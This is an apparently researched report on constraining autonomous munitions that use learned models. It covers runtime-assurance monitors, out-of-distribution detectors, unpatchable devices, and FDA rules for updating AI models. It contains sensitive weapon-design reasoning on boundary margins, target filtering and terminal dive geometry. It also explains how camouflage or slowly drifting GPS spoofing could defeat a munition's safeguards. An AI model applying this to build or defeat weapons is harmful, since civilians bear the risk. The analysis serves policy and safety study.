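The decision fell to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the group works. The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents were enough to block the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states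 that wanted a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it.

The conference instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. In the meantime, a state that wants to field a weapon with open-ended learning has to satisfy only existing law and its own policy.

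## What can limit a weapon after launch when no one can reach it?

Until states agree on binding rules, the main restraints on a munition in flight are the limits its designers and crew set before launch. These limits work the same way for a frozen model and a learning one, provided the learning software can't change them. Designers therefore need to keep the limits in separate software and test them separately from the model.

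### Timers, boundaries and permitted targets

A timer makes the example munition stop searching after 20 minutes, because a commander's knowledge of an area goes out of date. A field that was empty at dawn may be full of farm workers by eight. Together with a map boundary, the timer also limits how many civilian objects the munition can encounter. If the munition passes ten tractors and has a 1 percent chance of attacking each one, the chance that it attacks at least one is almost 10 percent. In a smaller area with five tractors, the chance is about 5 percent, even though the model is no better at recognising them.

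A map boundary depends on the munition's navigation. Suppose jamming forces the munition to rely on its motion sensors, so its estimated position may be wrong by up to 500 metres. To be sure of staying inside a 4-by-4-kilometre square, it has to turn back 500 metres before each edge, which leaves only 9 of the 16 square kilometres to search.

A list of permitted target classes protects a bus only if the model doesn't mislabel it as an armoured vehicle. Designers can add physical checks that don't depend on the label. With a rangefinder, the software could estimate a vehicle's length and reject anything shorter than 6 metres. That would spare most cars and many tractors, but not a combine harvester. It would also stop the munition from attacking small armoured cars.

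A munition can destroy itself if it finds no target or if its model's confidence in a target is too low to attack. This prevents the enemy from recovering the model and avoids leaving a live warhead in a field. But fragments fall on whatever is below, and the mechanism can fail. If 5,000 of 10,000 munitions find no target and 2 percent of those fail to self-destruct, 100 live warheads remain on the ground.

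### How does runtime assurance work?

Runtime assurance handles limits that require the weapon to act in time, such as turning before it crosses a boundary. In the most common design, called Simplex, a monitor switches between a complex controller, which normally flies the weapon, and a simpler fallback that engineers have verified. The complex controller can be an unverified neural network.

The monitor accepts a command only if the fallback could still keep the system within its limits afterwards. It isn't enough for the system to be within its limits now. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the strongest possible braking, the car is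 safe only while

v² ≤ 2ad

A car travelling at 100 miles an hour and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 125 metres to stop, so the monitor has to brake before the car gets that close.

The best-known system of this kind is Auto GCAS, which stops American fighters from flying into the ground. In this case, the unverified "controller" is the pilot. Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if the software levelled the wings and pulled up, and it takes over and flies that manoeuvre when the path comes too close to the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the pilot's instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS then took over, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

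Before the Air Force fielded the system, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.18 percent, but it assumes independent trials, and the 16 or so recoveries on each flight were hardly independent. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the software, and it had saved four pilots. Hobbs and colleagues put its reliability at 98 percent, a figure that presumably covers more than whether the recovery manoeuvre works.

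The US Air Force has also used automatic safeguards to test learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023, one programme staged a dogfight between an AI and a human pilot. William Gray, a safety pilot in that programme, told The Air Current that the safeguards, which he called "safety trips", protect the aircraft very well. Safety pilots on board could also disengage the AI, though they never had to during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. AI agents have since flown the aircraft through 27 intercepts in eight flights, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. These flights are encouraging, but they had a person as the last fallback, and the example munition does not.

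*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration with two aircraft in which a monitor chose between a neural network's collision-avoidance plan and a backup plan. The engineers also tried a deliberately defective network, which is a good test of a monitor, but Cofer gives no numerical results.

### Turning back at the boundary

The same method can keep the example munition inside its map boundary. At 40 metres per second, banked at 45 degrees, the munition has a turning radius of about 163 metres, so it needs that distance to turn parallel to a boundary it is flying straight at. A half-second delay adds 20 metres and a navigation error of 50 metres brings the total to 233. The monitor has to take over at that distance from the boundary, even if the complex controller was about to turn by itself. A tailwind of 15 metres per second would add roughly another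 100 metres, so engineers have to decide how strong a wind the guarantee should cover.

Two limits can also conflict. If the munition approaches a hill just inside the boundary, turning away from the hill might take it across the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems that deal with the most urgent danger first and may break another limit. Engineers can build one monitor that handles both limits together, but this costs more and takes longer.

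The fallback doesn't always have to be simple. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback, so even a neural network could serve as one. In such designs, the monitor checks each proposed escape route and keeps the last safe one in reserve. A separate problem is that the monitor intervenes too early if engineers underestimate the region from which a fallback can recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) address this by switching among several fallbacks, which gives the complex controller more room to operate. Their design stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

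### What does the ASTM standard require?

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) is a published standard for this approach. ASTM wrote it mainly for certifying civil unmanned aircraft. It requires an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one fallback, which it calls a recovery function. Designers must set a trigger threshold inside the true safety limit so that the fallback has time to act.

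They also have to calculate the system's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which a monitor can detect a problem and a fallback can deal with it:

coverage = (conditions some monitor covers) ∩ (conditions some fallback covers)

The standard provides no assurance outside this set. If the munition's monitor works in any weather but its fallback can't hold a turn in winds above 15 metres per second, the assurance ends at that wind speed.

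ASTM distinguishes four possible outcomes. The complex controller may never cross the threshold. If it does, the fallback may bring the aircraft back and return control, or it may keep the aircraft safe but have to retain control. It may also fail to keep the aircraft within its limits, which means the whole system has failed. ASTM advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

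This approach suits a model that changes, because engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time someone modifies the complex controller. ASTM wants developers to be able to upgrade that controller after certification with fewer changes to the approval. According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, the X-62A team could update an AI agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours. The same reasoning supports letting a munition's steering software learn in flight. The monitor would keep the munition inside the boundary whatever the software learned, as long as the monitor still predicted the munition's flight accurately. A bent fin could make those predictions wrong by widening the turning circle.

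### Why can't a monitor check whether a target is lawful?

All these limits depend on quantities that sensors can measure. Engineers write each limit as h(x) ≥ 0, where x describes the munition's state, such as its position and speed. For the map boundary, h could be the distance to the boundary minus the distance needed to turn. Nobody can write such a formula for "this is a lawful target", because whether a target is lawful can depend on who is using a vehicle, whether its crew is surrendering and which civilians are nearby.

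A monitor could check something narrower, such as whether the object is an armoured vehicle, but it would need its own recognition model. If engineers had a simple, verified model that could do this, they would use it to choose the targets. Cofer calls perception a strength of neural networks but also the hardest thing to verify, because the networks are large and it is difficult to write requirements for them. The Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance for testing autonomous systems, but it warns that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

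Engineers can still turn parts of the legal question into measurements. For example, a crew could load the coordinates of every known hospital, and the monitor could block any attack within 500 metres of one. This would protect those hospitals but not an ambulance on the road.

### Can the munition recognise an unfamiliar image?

Another kind of monitor checks whether an image resembles those used to train the model. The simplest score is the model's own uncertainty:

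u = 1 − (the highest probability the model gives to any label)

This often fails because the model has to divide 100 percent of its confidence among the labels it knows. If "combine harvester" isn't one of them, the model might be 97 percent confident that a combine is an armoured vehicle, so u would be only 0.03.

A second method uses the model's internal features, z. Engineers calculate the average μ of these features for training images of tanks, along with a matrix Σ that describes how they vary. The score for a new image is its distance from that average, adjusted for the usual variation:

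d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Other methods estimate how much the model's output depends on parameters that the training data left poorly determined. Cofer lists one of these, called SCOD, among the tools for trustworthy machine learning in aviation. With any method, designers choose a level of uncertainty above which the munition won't attack.

Detectors that flag unfamiliar images generally work better on images that look nothing like the training data than on objects that resemble a familiar class. In a munition, they are needed mostly for the lookalikes, such as a combine that resembles a tank in poor light. There appears to be no public record of how often detectors installed on weapons err in real battlefield conditions, so any error rate claimed from laboratory tests needs to be checked again on battlefield images.

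The model may also correctly recognise an unfamiliar image, such as a tank with a new cage. It may mistake a familiar-looking tractor for a tank because the training set contained several tractors that people had mislabelled as tanks.

No detector can catch every shift. Suppose a detector rejects 5 percent of familiar images. If the battlefield then produced only images the detector accepts, the mix would have changed, but the detector would never raise an alarm. Single images can also be ambiguous. If a tank and a loaded trailer look identical under a net, any detector that uses only the image must give them the same score. Designers therefore have to assume something about how unfamiliar objects will differ from familiar ones, and the enemy may find ways to make that assumption false.

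### How cautious should the threshold be?

In this hypothetical example, the model is ready to attack 1,000 vehicles, of which 900 are tanks and 100 are tractors. The designers add a detector with three possible settings. The error rates below are invented for illustration.

| Setting | Tanks needlessly spared | Tractors missed by the detector | Tanks attacked | Tractors attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
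| No detector | 0 | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| Loose | 9 (1%) | 70 | 891 | 70 |
| Medium | 45 (5%) | 40 | 855 | 40 |
| Strict | 180 (20%) | 10 | 720 | 10 |

Changing the setting from loose to medium saves 30 tractors but gives up 36 attacks on tanks, and changing from medium to strict saves another 30 but gives up 135 more attacks. If only 10 of the 1,000 vehicles were tractors, the strict setting would give up 198 attacks on tanks to save nine tractors. A commander might accept that loss near a village but not in an empty desert, so it would make sense to let the crew choose the setting before launch. Auto GCAS similarly lets pilots choose between two levels of protection.

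A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of familiar images would also raise about 120 false alarms in a flight of 12,000 images. If a single alarm ended the mission, almost no munition would attack. Designers could instead require several alarms in a row before ending the mission, or let the munition abandon one vehicle and keep searching.

Too many false alarms can also lead people to remove a safeguard. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single needless recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. The designers therefore put doing no harm and not interfering ahead of preventing collisions. They had pilots fly toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and based on the results, set the automatic recovery to start later than an alert pilot would act. A munition's crew can't switch off a detector in flight, but an army that sees too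 many munitions abort may order the next batch without detectors.

### Can the enemy exploit these rules?

If the munition rejects unfamiliar objects, an enemy can make it abort by covering tanks with oddly shaped frames and brightly patterned sheets. This is easier than making it mistake a tank for a bus, because the tank only has to look strange. Letting the munition keep searching after an abort would make the tactic harder, because the enemy would then have to disguise every tank in the area.

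False satellite signals are more dangerous. If they make the munition calculate that it has left its area, it will turn back or destroy itself. If they make a town appear to lie inside the area, the boundary may no longer protect the town. ASTM's input manager is meant to catch bad data by comparing measurements. It would easily reject a position that jumps 3 kilometres in a second, because the munition can't fly that fast. But a false position that drifts by 2 metres per second looks much like the effect of wind, and after ten minutes it would be wrong by 1.2 kilometres. Auto GCAS also depends on GPS, along with a digital map of the terrain, according to AFRL.

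Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance gives attackers more software to attack. The Department of Defense counts it as an extra defence, since a separate monitor can override corrupted code. It can do both, and the defence is stronger if the monitor uses different sensors and runs on a different chip.

### Is there a safe fallback in the last seconds?

Runtime assurance works best when the system has somewhere safe to go and can stay there. The example munition can circle only until its battery runs out, so its designers have to choose where it will come down. If the crew picks an empty field 5 kilometres away, the munition needs 125 seconds to get there at 40 metres per second. The monitor therefore has to end the search while the battery still has at least that much flying time left, plus a reserve for headwinds.

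Once the munition dives, it soon becomes too low to pull up. Suppose it descends at 45 degrees and 60 metres per second, and can pull up with an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared. It loses about 21 metres of height during a half-second delay before the pull-up, and another 53 metres while pulling up. Below about 74 metres, it will hit the ground whatever the monitor does. It reaches that height about 1.7 seconds before impact, when it is still about 105 metres from the target.

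After that, the fallback can only reduce the harm. The munition could keep its warhead from exploding, though a person in its path might still die. It could instead swerve, moving about 10 metres sideways in the last second with the same acceleration, but nobody has checked what is there. A rule to swerve away from a suspected tractor might send the munition into a farmer standing beside the tractor.

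The camera gets its clearest view only in these last seconds, so designers could have the munition fly past each vehicle at 100 metres before attacking. This would let it take a close look and still climb away, but it would also warn a tank crew and give them time to shoot it down.

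## What happened with civilian devices that could not be patched?

Limits set before launch cover only dangers that somebody foresaw. Manufacturers of phones, medical implants and industrial equipment have often learned of a flaw after selling thousands or millions of devices, some of which couldn't accept new software. Their experience gives some idea of what an army could do if it found a serious fault in the example munitions' model after filling its depots with them.

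### Why can't some devices be updated?

Designers sometimes make code permanent on purpose. When a phone starts, the first instructions it runs come from read-only memory inside the processor, and they check the software that loads next. If an attacker could rewrite those instructions, nobody could trust the later checks. But the manufacturer can't rewrite them either, so any mistake in them remains for the life of the chip.

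Other devices cannot receive new software after they are sold. A manufacturer may also depend on another company's code. In CyberScoop's *‘Ripple’ effect*, Shlomi Oberman, head of the security company JSOF, explains that some suppliers have closed, and that other code is so deep inside a bought-in component that it is very hard to patch.

A manufacturer may also skip an update to avoid having to get the device approved again. For American medical devices, this obstacle may be smaller than it sounds. According to *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers security updates routine and often doesn't review them again. The obstacle is larger for a fielded US weapon because Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after every change.

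### Phones and insulin pumps

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a way to run unauthorised code on Apple devices by exploiting a mistake in their permanent start-up code. A notice by Hatleback, Dormann and Manion for the security coordination centre CERT/CC lists every iPhone model from the 4S to the X as vulnerable, along with some iPads, watches and other products. It gives no total, but Apple sold more than 200 million iPhones a year from 2015 to 2018, so the number of vulnerable devices was probably in the hundreds of millions.

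The phones had no known practical fix, and the only certain remedy was to replace them. However, an attacker needed the phone in hand, restarting it removed the attacker's changes, and the most sensitive data stayed protected unless the attacker also had the owner's PIN or fingerprint. Most owners could reasonably keep their phones until they wanted new ones, so replacement took years and happened mostly through ordinary sales.

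Replacing a device doesn't guarantee that the new one will have better permanent code. In June 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* reported a different flaw of the same kind in the next two generations of chips. Someone who replaced an iPhone X with the following year's model to escape the first flaw would have bought a phone with the second flaw.

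Medtronic's insulin pumps were far fewer, but the possible harm was much worse. Someone nearby could connect to a pump by radio and make it deliver too much insulin or none, according to the FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019). Medtronic could not update the pumps, so it recalled them and offered replacements. The American Hospital Association (2019) reported that about 4,000 US patients were using them. The FDA knew of no patients harmed by such an attack.

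For some models, the recall covered only pumps with older software. Medtronic had evidently sold later units with safer software but could not install it on the older pumps. The maker of a sealed munition would have the same problem with stock it had already delivered.

The FDA announced the recall on 27 June 2019 but set no date for completing the exchange. Patients had to ask their doctors to prescribe a new model. In the meantime, the FDA advised them to keep the pump under their control, pay attention to its alarms and check their blood sugar closely, precautions that nobody could take for a munition in flight.

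### One library in many products

Ripple20 is a set of 19 flaws in a software library from Treck, a small company. The library lets a device communicate over a network, and manufacturers had built it into printers, medical equipment and industrial controllers. JSOF made the flaws public on 16 June 2020. The worst could let an attacker take control of a device remotely.

Nobody had a complete list of the products that contained the library. CyberScoop reported that JSOF believed tens of millions of devices could be affected, while SC Magazine's *Ripple20 bugs in scores of IoT devices reveal third-party code dangers* put the figure in the hundreds of millions. Treck had released a corrected version on 30 March, 11 weeks before the announcement, but each manufacturer had to find out whether it used the library, build the correction into its own products and get it to their owners. CISA, the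 US cybersecurity agency, was still adding an affected manufacturer to its advisory, *Treck TCP/IP Stack (Update I)*, in September 2024, more than four years after the announcement. The agency advised owners to keep vulnerable equipment off the internet, behind firewalls and separate from office networks.

Forescout Research Labs' *Concluding Project Memoria* tracked how manufacturers responded to Ripple20 and five related sets of flaws. Of 422 manufacturers that might have used the affected code, 81 answered publicly, and 36 of those confirmed they had a vulnerable product. Ten of the 36 would not provide patches and three were still working on them, which leaves 23 that had provided them.

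Forescout reports that only 5.5 percent of the manufacturers (23 of 422) had patched. This probably makes the response look worse than it was, because about half of the manufacturers that answered were not affected. Of those with a confirmed problem, 64 percent had patched. The manufacturers that never answered are a bigger worry, because their customers had no way of knowing whether they were at risk.

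Forescout recommends a software bill of materials, a list of all the components in a product. For a munition, this could include the model version, the pre-trained network that developers started from, and the software that prepares camera images. If two manufacturers built different munitions on the same pre-trained network, an army that found a fault in one would know to check the other.

### The pacemaker update that most patients did not get

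Abbott's pacemakers could be patched, but the patch came a year after claims of security flaws were published. According to The Washington Times (2017), the investment firm Muddy Waters published the claims about St. Jude Medical's heart devices in August 2016. Muddy Waters was a short seller, so it stood to profit if St. Jude's share price fell, and St. Jude sued it for defamation. Abbott then bought St. Jude and released updates for the bedside transmitters in January 2017 and for the pacemakers themselves that August.

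A nearby attacker could have bypassed the pacemaker's check on who was sending it commands, then changed its settings or drained its battery. About 465,000 of the pacemakers were in US patients, according to the American Hospital Association (2017), and ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* gives a total of about 750,000. Clinic staff could install the security update by radio in about three minutes. The FDA and Abbott advised against removing pacemakers as a precaution.

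ICS-CERT's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) warned that the update itself could make a pacemaker lose its settings or stop working altogether. It advised doctors to consider updating patients who depended on their pacemakers in a place where temporary pacing and a replacement device were available. *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (Qian, Channels and colleagues, 2022) cites a rate of 0.003 percent for permanent malfunctions after such updates. At that rate, updating all 465,000 affected American pacemakers would have caused permanent malfunctions in about 14 of them.

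Few patients got the update. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath* cites a study in which 25 percent received it at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. Qian and colleagues reported that clinics had updated only 24 percent of the eligible Abbott pacemakers and defibrillators by January 2022. Many of the patients who went without the update may have made a sensible choice, since its risk was small but known and nobody had seen a real attack.

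However, partial updating created a new problem. Abbott had updated nearly all the bedside transmitters remotely, while most implants still ran old software. Qian and colleagues describe a patient whose defibrillator apparently misidentified a series of radio connections with an updated transmitter as an attack. It switched to a backup mode that delivers a shock whenever the heart rate exceeds 146 beats a minute. The patient had a rhythm disorder that could push the rate above 150, and received two shocks that were probably unnecessary.

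This is a single case, and its cause is only probable, but it gives weapon testers two things to check. They can test whether a new model works with every older version of the camera and steering software in the stockpile, and whether the fallback is safe in the conditions most likely to trigger it.

An army can order its depot crews to install an update, so it should do much better than 24 percent. It would need good records to know which munitions the crews had missed.

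### What remedies remain without a patch?

*Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) reviews all 18 cybersecurity alerts that the FDA issued between June 2013 and January 2025. When a patch was missing or impossible, the advice ranged from isolating a device to recalling it. About 1,200 infusion pumps needed new hardware. Some defibrillators couldn't accept an update, so doctors could choose to turn off the devices' radios.

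| Remedy | Civilian example | Munition in storage | Munition in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A hospital takes a vulnerable pump off its network | Protects the loading port from tampering but leaves the model's errors | It already has no link |
| Recall | Medtronic takes back its pumps | Possible if the army knows which version each munition has | Impossible |
| Replacement | An owner buys a phone with a different chip | Crews can fit a new computer, or the army can buy new munitions | Impossible |
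| Restricted use | A doctor turns off a defibrillator's radio | Commanders can stop using it in snow or near farms | Only limits set before launch still apply |
| Accepted risk | A patient keeps the old pacemaker software | Commanders can launch it anyway | The only option left if the fault comes to light now |

Isolation is probably the easiest remedy for a hospital, but it does little for a camera-guided munition. An attacker reaches a hospital pump through the network, so disconnecting the pump removes most of the danger. Misleading images reach the munition's model through its camera, which can't be removed because the munition needs it to find a tank.

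Replacing the computer is more promising. If the part costs $300 and a crew needs an hour to fit it, refitting 10,000 munitions would cost $3 million plus labour and take ten crews 125 working days. Loading a new model through a port would take the same crews about a month. A removable computer would therefore be a useful precaution even in a munition that nobody plans to update.

Restricting use is the fastest remedy, because an order can reach units within hours. It works well if the fault occurs in conditions commanders can recognise, such as snow. But if the model sometimes attacks tractors for no apparent reason, commanders may have to keep the munition away from all farmland, which could make it nearly useless in Ukraine.

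A pacemaker patient who declines the update risks their own health, but when a commander launches a munition with a known fault, farmers bear much of the danger. Menon notes that the FDA had no reports of injuries or deaths from the flaws described in its alerts, but an enemy has far more reason to exploit a fault in a weapon than most people have to attack a stranger's pacemaker.

### What does European law now require?

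The broadest legal response is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. The Act entered into force in December 2024, but its reporting duties only took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. Most of the other duties start in December 2027, and The IT Nerd's *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU’s new vulnerability reporting mandates* (2026) says most companies had been concentrating on that deadline.

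A manufacturer must now send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days after a corrective measure, such as a patch, becomes available, while the final report on a severe incident is due a month after the fuller notification.

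That last deadline could apply even to a device that nobody can patch. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) describes the trigger as a "corrective or mitigating measure", which is also the Act's wording, so advice to disconnect the device could start the 14 days.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also handle flaws in a new product throughout its support period. That period must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time, and it should be longer for products with longer lives. The manufacturer must tell buyers the month and year support will end. Products must generally be able to receive security updates, and a manufacturer that can't make a product comply with the Act may have to withdraw or recall it.

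These rules would have helped in some of the earlier cases more than in others. Checkm8 became public eight years after Apple began selling the iPhone 4S, so a five-year minimum would have expired for that phone but not for the iPhone X, which was two years old. Apple still could not have patched the iPhone X, because the flaw was in read-only memory. The Act also requires manufacturers to draw up a bill of materials, which would have made it easier to find products with Treck's library. Insulin pumps and pacemakers come under the EU's separate rules for medical devices.

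The Act exempts products developed exclusively for defence, so the example munition falls outside it. A commercial computer inside the munition could still be covered if its manufacturer sells it on the open market. But five years of support would cover only half of the munition's ten years in a depot, so an army would have to negotiate a longer period in its contract.

A 2023 US law requires makers of connected medical devices to plan how they will monitor and fix security flaws. Menon complains that the FDA's guidance sets no specific deadlines for patches.

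### Is a faulty model like faulty software?

A typical software flaw is in a specific part of the code. If a program fails to check the length of a message, a programmer can add the check, and the program will then reject every message that is too long. But a model's mistake about a tractor comes from the combined effect of many parameters, and engineers usually can't correct only that mistake by changing one of them.

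Retraining the model may introduce new errors. Suppose the munition's old model misreads 200 of 10,000 test images. A new version corrects 150 of these errors but misreads 60 images that the old one got right, so it makes 110 errors in all. The new version is clearly more accurate on average, but if the old errors were mostly missed tanks and the new ones are mostly tractors labelled as tanks, the army may be better off with the old version.

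The contrast between software and models isn't absolute. Programmers can break one part of a program while repairing another, and software flaws often come in groups. Forescout counted 97 flaws across 14 network libraries and traced many to the same few kinds of programming mistake. After JSOF reported 19 flaws in Treck's library, Intel found four more. Some model faults also have a simple remedy outside the model, such as a rule that sets a minimum length for targets.

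A more important difference is that most of the flaws in these civilian devices do harm only when somebody exploits them. A phone with flawed start-up code works normally unless someone attacks it, but a recognition model can start to fail without any attacker, because snow falls or an army buys new trucks. It is therefore much safer to keep using an old phone than an old recognition model.

No public study seems to have followed an AI product for years after it shipped with no way to update it. The civilian record doesn't show how quickly such a product would become unreliable, because the pumps' software worked in 2019 as it had on the day of sale, and only people's knowledge of its flaws had changed. An army could collect some of the missing evidence cheaply, without firing a munition, by keeping a copy of every model it loads. Engineers could then run all the copies on this year's battlefield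 video and compare the error rates of models that are one, three and five years old.

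## How do civilian regulators treat models that change?

Regulators of medical devices and aircraft mostly approve models that stay frozen while in use. They differ over how a manufacturer may replace one version with another, and over whether a product may ever change its own model. The FDA has done the most work on replacing versions. It lets manufacturers get approval in advance for certain future changes, along with the tests that each change must pass. An army could use much of this approach for updates between missions, though an enemy would make it harder to keep the tests current.

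### From locked algorithms to pre-approved changes

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA distinguished "locked" algorithms, which are frozen, from "adaptive" ones, which keep learning from use. Under the FDA's rules, a company generally has to apply again before making any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. If engineers improved a model every few months, the company could have to apply each time.

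The agency therefore proposed the predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, so a company needs no new application for a change that follows an FDA-approved plan. The FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency first finalised in December 2024. It isn't binding, and companies can still apply separately for each change.

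A plan has three parts. The first lists the changes the company intends to make, which the FDA prefers to be few, specific and testable. The second is a protocol for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing the model, with pass marks set in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The company should also commit in writing to record any failed test and not to release a version that misses its pass marks. It may retest only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. If it releases a significant change outside the plan without a new application, the FDA can seize the product.

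Under the protocol, testers compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed. If testers compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates could each lower the share of sick patients detected by one percentage point and still pass, for a total loss of ten points.

### An alarm in intensive care

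One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing more patients. Its plan therefore requires a significant fall in false alarms and sets a margin, m, for the sensitivity S, which is the share of unstable patients the model detects. The new version passes on sensitivity if

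lower confidence limit of (S_new − S_old) > −m

The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the ones here are invented. The old version detects 90 percent of unstable patients, and m is 2 points. The new version detects 89.5 percent, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to +0.5 points. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the new version, update the instructions and tell the hospitals. With fewer test patients, the interval might have been −3 to +2. The new version would then have failed even though it still detected 89.5 percent, because the test couldn't rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

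In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. This is useful, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to apply again before it can advertise it. In another example, the plan for software that examines photographs of skin covers new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard, but not a thermal camera. By the same logic, a plan for munitions with ordinary cameras would not have covered the switch to thermal cameras that Ukraine's drone makers began after the fog at Pokrovsk.

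### A real update

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose a serious lung disease from CT scans. Its first version used only the scans. The second adds another network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested this update under a plan the FDA had approved with the original product, and they describe the test in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Staff of the manufacturer, Imvaria, co-wrote the paper.

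They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had contributed to the training data.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease identified, of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Other patients correctly ruled out, of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan had set a margin of 10 points, so the new version passed easily. The two versions disagreed on about ten patients, and the new one got six more right overall, so it must have corrected about eight errors and made about two new ones.

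A margin of 10 points is generous for a test that finds 41 percent of the patients with the disease. In principle, an update could have missed almost a quarter of those patients and still passed. This may be acceptable when doctors have other evidence and can still order a biopsy, but an army should not accept a new model that attacks up to ten more of every hundred tractors it encounters. With a margin of 1 point, the same confidence interval would have been too wide to show that the new version was no less sensitive than the old one.

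The product also keeps the old model and uses it when a patient's lung capacity value is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients. Designers of a munition with two cameras could similarly keep a tested single-camera model for flights on which the second camera fails.

### Do any approved devices learn in use?

Few companies have adopted these plans so far. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of them (5.4 percent) had a plan. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect that companies face barriers nobody has yet identified.

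*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share, with plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 percent). Its sample probably omits many devices, because *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA authorised about 279 a year between January 2023 and June 2026. The lower share is probably more accurate.

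A plan can also cover changes that software makes by itself, which the FDA calls continuous learning. FDA official Nicholas Petrick confirmed this in the agency's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025). The agency suggests companies set "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates, which is close to bounded adaptation. It also wants companies to discuss such plans with its staff before applying.

There appears to be no public record of an authorised device using this option. When the FDA finalised its advice in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were locked. Nearly two years later, *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) described marketed devices as still "generally locked". The FDA therefore has a procedure for approving a model that learns in use, but there is apparently no public example to show how well it works.

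### Why aviation regulators prefer finished models

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes a similar distinction in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It calls a model "learned" if engineers train it beforehand and it stays the same in operation, and "learning" if it continues to change. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned models, though engineers will need new methods to show that the models comply. It treats learning systems as a subject for research.

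A learned model is difficult to approve even if it is frozen. Engineers can trace each function in ordinary aircraft software to a requirement that explains why it is there, but they can't do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network. The FAA suggests that extensive stress tests of the model, followed by tests of the whole system and the aircraft, might fill part of this gap.

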